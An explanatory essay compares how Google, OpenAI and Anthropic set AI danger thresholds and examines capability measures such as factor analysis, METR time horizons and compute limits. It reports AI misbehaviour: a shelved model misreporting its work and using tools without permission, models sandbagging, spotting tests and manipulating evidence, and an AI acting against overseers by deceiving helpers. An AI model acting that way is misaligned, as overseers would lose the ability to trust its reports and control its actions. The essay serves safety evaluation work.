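Google must periodically assess the risks of a model that reaches the level, including the risks of some internal uses, such as building security systems or automating AI research. Covering internal use is important because a model can have far more access inside the company than a customer would give it. But Google requires an acceptable result only before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use, and it may keep developing the model in the meantime.

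OpenAI puts its three entries among its research categories, below the capabilities it formally tracks. In 2025 it split up a broader tracked category called model autonomy. It kept self-improvement on the main list and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to the research list because it thought their threat models were not yet mature enough. Some research categories also cause no direct harm. Sandbagging, for example, is a concern because it can invalidate a test for some other danger.

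OpenAI's potential responses reflect this supporting role. If it finds sandbagging, it can look for a better way to bring out the model's abilities, or use a cautious upper estimate of them. If a model tends to undermine safeguards and has also reached a High or Critical threshold, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards still work despite this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the new categories but raises the concern that models might undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice. The concern is reasonable, because this response begins only after somebody has found the problem.

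Anthropic has a full threshold for misaligned systems, and its definition is the most concrete of the three. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks that in the near term this is most likely to happen at an AI company, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. It expects government and other high-stakes settings to become relevant later.

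### Access and propensity

Anthropic's threshold requires only moderate ability because access can make up for a lack of skill. A bookkeeper who wants to steal from a large firm does not need great skill if nobody else looks at the accounts. Similarly, a middling model that checks all of a company's safety research could do more damage than a stronger one on a sealed computer. Anthropic calls its table a list of capability *or usage* thresholds, and a company can cross this threshold by giving an existing model more responsibility, without training a new model.

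Carlsmith's report divides the argument for catastrophe into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. These estimates give a rough idea of how much the risk depends on things other than ability.

| Step | Estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build systems with all three properties at an acceptable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
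| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives the overall probability:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

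Only the first step is about whether such systems will be possible. If that were certain, Carlsmith's overall estimate would rise from about 5% to about 8%. The remaining uncertainty is about what people choose to build and use, what the systems tend to do, and whether anyone can stop them. These estimates are personal judgements, and Carlsmith later raised the overall figure to more than 10%. But if the structure of the argument is right, a complete list of capabilities would still leave most of it unsettled.

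Google builds propensity directly into its rules. A model that has reached the tracked level can pass without evidence that the precautions work, provided it has adequate security and Google judges it very unlikely to have the propensities that a serious risk would require. The exemption does not apply at Google's higher levels for automated AI research, where propensities count as evidence about the remaining risk but are not enough on their own to clear a model. This limit is reasonable because misjudging a model's propensities would do more harm at the higher levels.

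OpenAI's framework sets out five kinds of claim that could support safeguards against a misaligned model. The first is that the model lacks the ability to carry out the harmful task alone. Two are about how the model tends to behave, that it applies human values in new situations and that it reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm. The other two are about precautions around the model, that oversight detects and stops harmful actions and that restricted permissions leave it no means of carrying them out. The first claim is the easiest to defend, but it stops being true as models improve.

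OpenAI's releases in September 2026 show how much a model's behaviour can affect the decision to release it. At the start of the month, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks and would need stronger safeguards for release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came out that month. By the end of the month, OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

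Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model OpenAI shelved was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

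OpenAI released a model that had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capability, but held back the successor because of how it behaved. A capability checklist would have missed this difference. The comparison is imperfect because the newer model was also better at working alone, which may have given it more opportunities to overstep. Sehwag and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They tested many models under pressure and found that general capability was a poor guide to which ones would use a forbidden tool.

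### Why propensities are hard to measure

The main objection to relying on propensity is that nobody can measure it well. A single success proves that a model has an ability, but no amount of good behaviour proves that it will always behave well, and dangerous propensities may appear only rarely.

The arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.3% of tasks, and testers run 1,000 independent trials. The chance that they see no misbehaviour at all is

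(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in 20. A thousand clean trials are therefore good evidence that the rate is below roughly 0.3%, but no better than that. If a company then used the model for a million tasks, it could still face about 3,000 cases of misbehaviour. To get the same assurance about a rate of one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials.

That calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, and a model with situational awareness may not. If a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten, testers would measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true one. Running more trials would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

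Anthropic says in its policy that it expects to keep meeting its own standard for misaligned systems but will not guarantee it, because AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It also wants its outside reviewers to understand how tests of capabilities and propensities can mislead. It recommends that, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

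Tests can also miss a propensity because they are too short or too familiar. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that OpenAI staff used in their own work. During this limited use, they saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The paper explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A five-minute test gives few such opportunities, even if the model doesn't know it is being tested.

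A model might hide an ability during a capability test by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Testers have better remedies for this than for hidden propensities. They can train the model further on the task to draw out what it can do, and if they are still unsure, they can assume it has the ability. A developer that assumed the worst about every model's propensities, however, could never give any of them useful access.

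Tests of propensity are still useful. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did badly on the company's tests, so at least some bad tendencies can be detected. A failure is more trustworthy than a pass, because a model that hides its bad behaviour will also pass. Shevlane and colleagues suggest testing for several bad tendencies, including resisting shutdown, trying to gain power, and colluding with other AI systems against human interests.

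This asymmetry is a serious problem for Google's exemption, which clears a model based on a judgement about its propensity. The exemption applies to models that have reached a level defined partly by situational awareness, and these are the models most likely to recognise a test. If Google relied mainly on tests, the exemption would therefore be least reliable for the models it was written for. Google could also meet its demanding standard of "very unlikely" with evidence from monitored use or from studying a model's internal workings.

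Situational awareness belongs on the list because it affects how far testers can trust almost every other result, even though it does no damage on its own. When a model has little of it, testers can mostly trust results that show no propensity for harm. As it grows, developers need to give more weight to what the model can do and what it has access to.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities works only while models are weak. Anthropic expects the first safety arguments at its threshold to rely heavily on what models cannot do, and later ones to add internal barriers, monitoring and evidence about what models are inclined to do. Access is easier for a developer to control at any level of ability, because the developer can inspect the permissions it has granted without guessing what a model would do with others. But restricting an AI's access to important systems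 also limits how much important work it can do.

OpenAI's changes since August 2026 combine these kinds of precaution. It tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of this kind on a frontier model. Google's tracked level, by contrast, lets development continue while the assessment is unfinished.

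## Whether one measure of general ability could replace the list

A checklist leaves untested any danger its writers overlook. Some researchers would measure only general ability instead. If a model that gets better at algebra and essays nearly always gets better at hacking and virology too, evaluators could use one score as a warning of all the dangers, including those nobody has thought of.

### The case for one number

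One measure could plausibly replace the list because dangerous work consists largely of ordinary work. Someone breaking into a company's network has to read documentation, write code, remember what she has already tried and change her plan when it fails, much as a programmer building an online shop does. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on hundreds of kinds of task, the model's skill at exploiting software flaws improved steadily along with its other skills.

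A single measure would also be practical. Companies already run general tests on every model, and people can write test questions in subjects like algebra without a security clearance. A general measure would be harder to cheat because, while a developer can train a model to do badly on one narrow test of hacking, keeping it below a general threshold would mean making it worse at nearly everything customers pay for.

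To work as a warning, general ability only has to stay correlated with the dangerous abilities, even in models that nobody has built yet.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis measures how far a single dimension can account for scores on different tests. Here are invented results for five models.

| Invented model | Science | Mathematics | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20 |
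| B | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 50 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. In this table, science correlates at 0.8 with each of the other tests, and mathematics and hacking correlate at 0.7 with each other.

Suppose that one hidden ability explains all of this. Each test then has a *loading*, which is its correlation with the hidden ability, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If the loadings are *s*, *m* and *h*, then

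*sm* = 0.8, *sh* = 0.8, *mh* = 0.7

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only *s*:

*s*² = (0.8 × 0.8) / 0.7 ≈ 0.91

The same method gives 0.70 for both *m*² and *h*². A squared loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the general factor accounts for, and the average across the three tests is about 77%. Someone who knew only a model's science and mathematics scores could therefore make a fair guess at its hacking score.

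Real correlations never fit this neatly. Software finds the loadings that come closest, and researchers check whether a second factor would improve the fit.

The calculation does not show that a single ability causes the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* explains that psychologists still disagree about whether the human general factor is a real capacity or just a useful summary, since tests that draw on overlapping skills can produce such a factor without any common cause. This matters for a warning system because a common cause would probably keep the scores correlated in a new kind of model, while a summary of old models might not apply to it.

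### What researchers found in language models

The early results were mixed. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension was the largest factor, accounting for 33% of the variation that the tasks shared. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, so models that did better on comprehension tended to do better on the other two as well.

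Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more data. They took 3,862 models from a public repository and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. Scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

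Part of that gap comes from the length of the tests. A model can answer 10,000 questions without getting tired, which makes its scores more reliable and the correlations higher. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence because their tests covered a narrow range, with nothing on spatial ability.

Studies of newer models have produced different results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that on four common tests, the main dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models from the year to March 2024. That fell to 80% for the next six months and 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. This could mean that general ability is splitting into separate abilities, but the last group contains only four models. With so few, the main dimension would account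 for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a much larger sample of 156 models on 10 tests and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper treats this result partly as a criticism of the tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Time also inflates these correlations. Recent models are better than early ones at almost everything, so almost any two abilities will rise together even if each improved for its own reasons. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but a tall six-year-old doesn't necessarily know more words than a short one.

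None of these studies was designed to measure danger. Ilić and Gignac's closest measure was a set of questions on computer security, which they averaged with questions on marketing and general facts. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, came closer. They gave dozens of models a general score based on ordinary benchmarks and compared it with the models' results on tests used in safety research. Results on many of the safety tests were highly correlated with general ability and with the computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues were warning that a company could pass off a more capable model as a safer one, but their comparison also included a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The generally stronger models answered more of its questions correctly.

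That supports using one number as a guide to what models know, but not as a guide to propensity, which general capability predicted poorly in the tests by Sehwag and colleagues.

### Epoch's capabilities index

A general score also has to work across several years, but benchmarks become too easy as models improve. Once every new model scores over 90% on a test, the test can no longer distinguish between them, and there may be no test that is useful for both 2023 and 2026 models.

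The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by linking the tests together. Two pupils who sat different exams are hard to compare directly, but if enough other pupils sat both, their marks show which exam was harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this idea to models, using a technique called item-response theory. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*A* − *D*)))

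where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *k* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results together. Estimated ability rises in roughly a straight line over time, although the method uses no release dates.

The Epoch Capabilities Index publishes these estimates on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Frontier Lag* (2026) groups the underlying tests into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Biological weapons and cyberattacks have no separate group, so the index reflects a model's abilities in those areas only as far as they correlate with its abilities in the listed groups. A score of 150 means only that a model is about as able as GPT-5. *On the estimation and validity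 of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this limitation as a trade-off of combining so many benchmarks.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a unit that is easier to understand, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt well over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

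*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year.

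METR notes several limits of this measure. A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster. The human times come from people new to the project, so they are closer to a freelancer's times than to an experienced employee's. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and models do worse on messier tasks. METR expects horizons in different fields to differ by several orders of magnitude.

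Even within software, the average hides large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tests also have to get harder as models improve. METR (2026) said in January that its updated set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and by May it was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. It added longer tasks for the November figures.

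A threshold based on this measure would be safer if it used the trend rather than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the measured horizon were 10 hours, the true one could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

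### Where general measures already trigger action

Some laws use an even simpler measure, the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can present evidence that it does not. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so a compute threshold can give earlier warning than any test. A model also cannot avoid the threshold by sandbagging.

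Computing power is only a rough guide to ability, though. A model's size partly determines how much computing power it needs, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and general ability, which accounts for less than a third of the variation. A fixed threshold also becomes less informative as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about a ninth of that in two years and fall outside SB 53. These thresholds are reasonable for deciding which developers have to assess their models, but they cannot show whether a model is dangerous.

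Google similarly uses general benchmarks to help decide when to repeat a full assessment, but it relies on specific tests for the result. It normally assesses a new frontier model fully against its critical levels before the first release. For later versions, it checks for material changes using factors such as the model's size, origins and general benchmark scores, and it may also run shorter versions of its specific tests. It requires another full assessment if an improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe enough.

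Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on general ability more directly, because it is meant to detect a doubling in the overall rate of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Progress on Epoch's index had also roughly doubled in speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold. That is uncertain, because the range extends below a doubling and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, for this one entry a general measure is better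 than any narrow test, since the concern is that everything will speed up at once.

### Models trained without dangerous material

The correlation between general and dangerous abilities depends on training, so developers can deliberately change it. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of the model's training but kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program with its defences switched on, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose.

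| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the skill in place. This gives some support to using a single measure, because a model that is very good at programming seems to remain fairly good at breaking programs. Maier goes further and says the skill came with broad coding data and that nobody trained the model to hack. That is a little too strong, since Moonshot traced part of the skill to security tasks in its own training.

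Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on the company's test of long coding projects rose from 55.95% for the previous version, Kimi K3, to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. Between the same two versions, the share of exploit tasks solved rose from one-third to four-fifths. Percentages on different tests are not directly comparable, but anyone watching only the coding score would have seen a modest improvement.

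Coding scores can also rank models in the wrong order for hacking ability. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a public test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Yet Moonshot says its model is still behind the best closed models at hacking, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks.

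The original Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models in hacking skill in July, when British and American government institutes tested it on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to Forkast, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may be part of the explanation. A model trained this way could pick up the skills its teacher often shows and miss those it rarely shows.

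Removing knowledge of biological threats seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained fairly small language models from scratch, and for some of them filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the training text. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did just as well at unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning it when trained on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such material. Perhaps the result differs from Moonshot's because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, while the biology tests relied more on facts from a small number of documents.

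A single model of this kind can greatly weaken the correlation between two tests. Suppose we add a sixth model to the invented table. It scores 80 in science and 50 in mathematics, the same as model E, but only 10 in hacking, because its developer left everything about hacking out of its training material. The correlation between science and hacking falls from 0.8 to 0.35. The original 0.8 correctly described the first five models, which had all learned from much the same material.

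General ability still matters after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt. A more able model would presumably use it better, so giving a filtered model a search tool may bring its performance closer to what its general score would predict.

Some abilities can also improve faster than others without anyone intending it. Developers have made fast progress in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, but the method is harder to apply where nobody can quickly check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical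 arguments. A general score based mostly on checkable tasks could therefore overstate how well a model can do work that requires judgement, and how well it can carry out any attack that depends on such work.

### Dangerous tools without general ability

Specialised scientific tools are a harder problem for a single measure, because they can be dangerous with almost no general ability. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes how Urbina and colleagues changed a program for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxic molecules instead of penalising them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than VX. The researchers did not make any of them, so nobody knows how many would have worked. The program could not have answered any questions on the general tests,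 so it would have scored zero both before and after the change.

Models trained on DNA are another example. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King et al., 2025) reports using such models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria but not people. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Evo 2's developers had also left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for that model, which belongs to the same family. Still, the work shows that a model can design a working virus without being able to hold a conversation.

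Compute thresholds would miss these models too. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and letter:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴

This is about a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of California's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with the problem by setting two limits. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the limit was 10²³, a thousand times lower. To choose the lower limit, officials first had to decide that biology was a special danger, so they still needed a list.

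Supporters of a single measure can reply that these tools need a skilled user. A beginner would not know what to ask a DNA model for, or what to do with the result, and might need a capable general model to help. That is a good reason to worry more about general models as they improve, especially if they can operate specialised tools themselves. But a measure of general ability would still miss the danger from an expert who needs only the specialised tool.

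### What a general score can still do

A general score is most useful for deciding which models to examine first, because developers release far more models than anyone could test thoroughly for biological and cyber risks. A conventional language model that is weaker in every general area than one already found safe is probably a low priority. A large jump in the score is a good reason to test again early.

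A measure of general ability can also help evaluators notice when a specific result looks wrong. They can use earlier models to predict how well a new one should do at hacking, given its general ability, and compare that prediction with its test result. A model that does much better than expected may have had special training. One that does much worse may have had material removed, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, or the evaluators may have elicited its abilities poorly. If neither explanation fits, they should consider whether the model is sandbagging.

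## Which human abilities a dangerous system can do without

A model with a high general score can still lack an ability that nearly every person has, such as remembering today what happened yesterday. Such a gap is reassuring only if the harm in question, such as a long attack on a power grid, depends on the missing ability. Several models with large gaps of this kind have already reached a company's danger threshold, or come close enough to worry the company.

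### Models at the thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under new, stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as making the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and harder to steal. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required them if a model had reached the threshold for CBRN weapons, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it.

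OpenAI made similar decisions that summer. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that could do research, use a web browser and run code. OpenAI treated the product as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Three weeks later it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, with the same caveat. OpenAI first rated a model High for cyberattacks in February 2026, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate an attack.

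The doubt about Astra lasted 25 days, from OpenAI's first warning, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), to its conclusion that the model was Critical.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Company's conclusion | Nearest comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's Level 3, CBRN weapons | Undetermined, treated as reached | No AGI score |
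| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence, treated as reached | No AGI score |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning version | OpenAI's High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence, treated as reached | AGI score of 57%, with 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High, cyberattacks | No definitive evidence, treated as reached | No AGI score, but the later GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3 |
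| August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI's Critical, cyberattacks | Could not rule it out | None yet |
| September 2026 | Astra | OpenAI's Critical, cyberattacks | Reached | No AGI score, but 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up |

GPT-5 is the only one of these models with a detailed human-style profile, and that profile does not exactly match the system OpenAI rated. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its automatic mode, which routes each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI's rating applies to the slower one. More reasoning might have raised GPT-5's induction score by a few points, but it would not have enabled the model to remember earlier conversations.

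In every case except the last, the company acted because it was unsure whether the model was dangerous, so most of the table does not prove that the models were. The table is still evidence against using the human profile as a safety check, because OpenAI could not have settled the question about biology by pointing out that GPT-5 had no long-term memory.

### Dangerous systems that are not AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues do not use their score in that way either. As well as AGI, Pandemic AI and Cyberwarfare AI, they define four types of AI that matter strategically, and note that some types could arrive before AGI or after it:

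- *Self-Sustaining AI* can run indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- *Recursive AI* can do all the work of AI research by itself and produce markedly more advanced systems.
- *Superintelligence* greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest.
- *Replacement AI* does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work.

Pandemic AI, Cyberwarfare AI and Recursive AI are defined by what a system can bring about, without reference to human faculties. A system could therefore meet one of these definitions and still score badly in any domain that the task does not require.

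These types may arrive at different times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cyberattacks, High in biology, and below High in AI self-improvement. Something close to Cyberwarfare AI has apparently come before anything close to Recursive AI.

The match is only approximate. OpenAI described Astra in terms of finding and exploiting unknown flaws, which is one of the two ways to reach OpenAI's Critical level. A system could find and exploit such flaws without being able to run a whole campaign against a power grid.

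### The removal test

A human ability belongs on a warning list if the path to harm would fail without it, even when the system has tools, written notes or a human helper. If the path would still work, the ability is not necessary for that harm, however important it is to people.

The test must allow only helpers the attacker could plausibly find. A team of leading experts could carry out many attacks without any AI, so if the system could always call on them, no ability would ever seem necessary.

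The threat model also has to specify whether the system has a human helper. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns a novice who uses the model, so there is always a person who can see, handle objects and remember. Its Critical threshold for cyberattacks concerns a model that works without human intervention, so nobody can make up for the abilities it lacks. An AI acting against its overseers cannot count on a willing helper, though it might hire or deceive someone.

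A long cyber campaign doesn't require anyone to hear a sound, hold an object or feel anything. The attacker has to learn about the target, which takes reading and general knowledge. It has to find and exploit a weakness, which takes technical knowledge, reasoning and programming. It then has to work towards its goal over days or weeks, keeping track of what it has done and changing its approach when something fails or the defenders react. Notes can serve as its memory, and ordinary software can do the parts that require speed. If the threat model includes a person, that person could supply the plan.

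### Human-centred bias

Researchers may be mistaken when they conclude that a model lacks some ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways researchers misjudge language models by holding them to human standards without good reason.

One of these mistakes, which they call *auxiliary oversight*, is assuming that a model failed a test because it lacked the ability in question, when something else caused the failure. A student who cannot solve a problem in her head may solve it with pen and paper. In one experiment they discuss, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

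The same problem arose in a dispute over whether language models could really reason by analogy. Models that did well on puzzles with strings of letters did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and some took this as evidence that the models could not. Others replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which language models did unreliably unless they could run code.

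The other mistake is *mechanistic chauvinism*, or dismissing an ability because the model's method differs from a person's. A model that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if no person would do it that way, whereas one that has only memorised a huge table of sums cannot, because it would fail on a new sum. This distinction matters for warnings too, because a memorised attack may fail against a new target, while a general skill may still work. But a successful attack does the same harm whether or not the attacker planned it as a human would.

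The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls a related habit *anthropofabulation*. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes it as judging non-humans against an inflated picture of human competence. For example, it would be odd to call an AI harmless because it has to keep lists and ask colleagues to make up for a poor memory. People forget things too, and no human criminal runs a long operation from memory alone.

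Defenders of judging AI by human abilities can point out that humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and that language models learned from text people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start with human abilities. They object only to treating those abilities as necessary conditions, because whether a model has a given competence is a question for experiments.

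Their view of aids is almost the reverse of the one behind the AGI score, which gives no credit for them. Testers should take away a system's notes to find out whether it has a human-like memory, but leave them in place to find out whether it is dangerous, because an attacker would let the system use them.

The table applies the removal test to ten human abilities and compares the results with the weight each has in the AGI score.

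| Ability | Points in the AGI score | GPT-5's points | Possible substitute | Place on a warning list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 0 | Notes and condensed records | Only as the ability to keep track of a long task, with aids |
| Planning | 1 | 1 | A person, if the path includes one | Yes |
| Metacognition | No entry | No entry | Quick feedback from the task | Yes |
| Theory of mind | 2 | 2 | A person, if the path includes one | Yes, for harms that depend on misleading people |
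| Vision | 10 | 4 | Text, or a person's description | Rarely |
| Hearing | 10 | 6 | Text | No |
| Reaction speed | 2 | 0 | Ordinary software | No |
| A body | No entry | No entry | A person's hands, or machines | No, but access to them is an affordance |
| Creativity | Within 6 for fluency | 4 of those 6 | Automated search, in part | Yes, for new weapons and new kinds of attack |
| Consciousness and emotion | No entry | No entry | None needed | No |

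### Long-term memory and continual learning

Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI. There is a good case that poor memory limits dangerous work too, because an attacker who forgot which approaches had failed would repeat them, which would waste time and might alert the defenders.

A system can keep track of its work without humanlike memory. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to use compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long task so the model can continue when its context window fills up. The model could work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* reports that the same method further improved performance on long tasks. OpenAI rated neither model High in cyberattack capability, so a good substitute for memory is not enough to reach that level.

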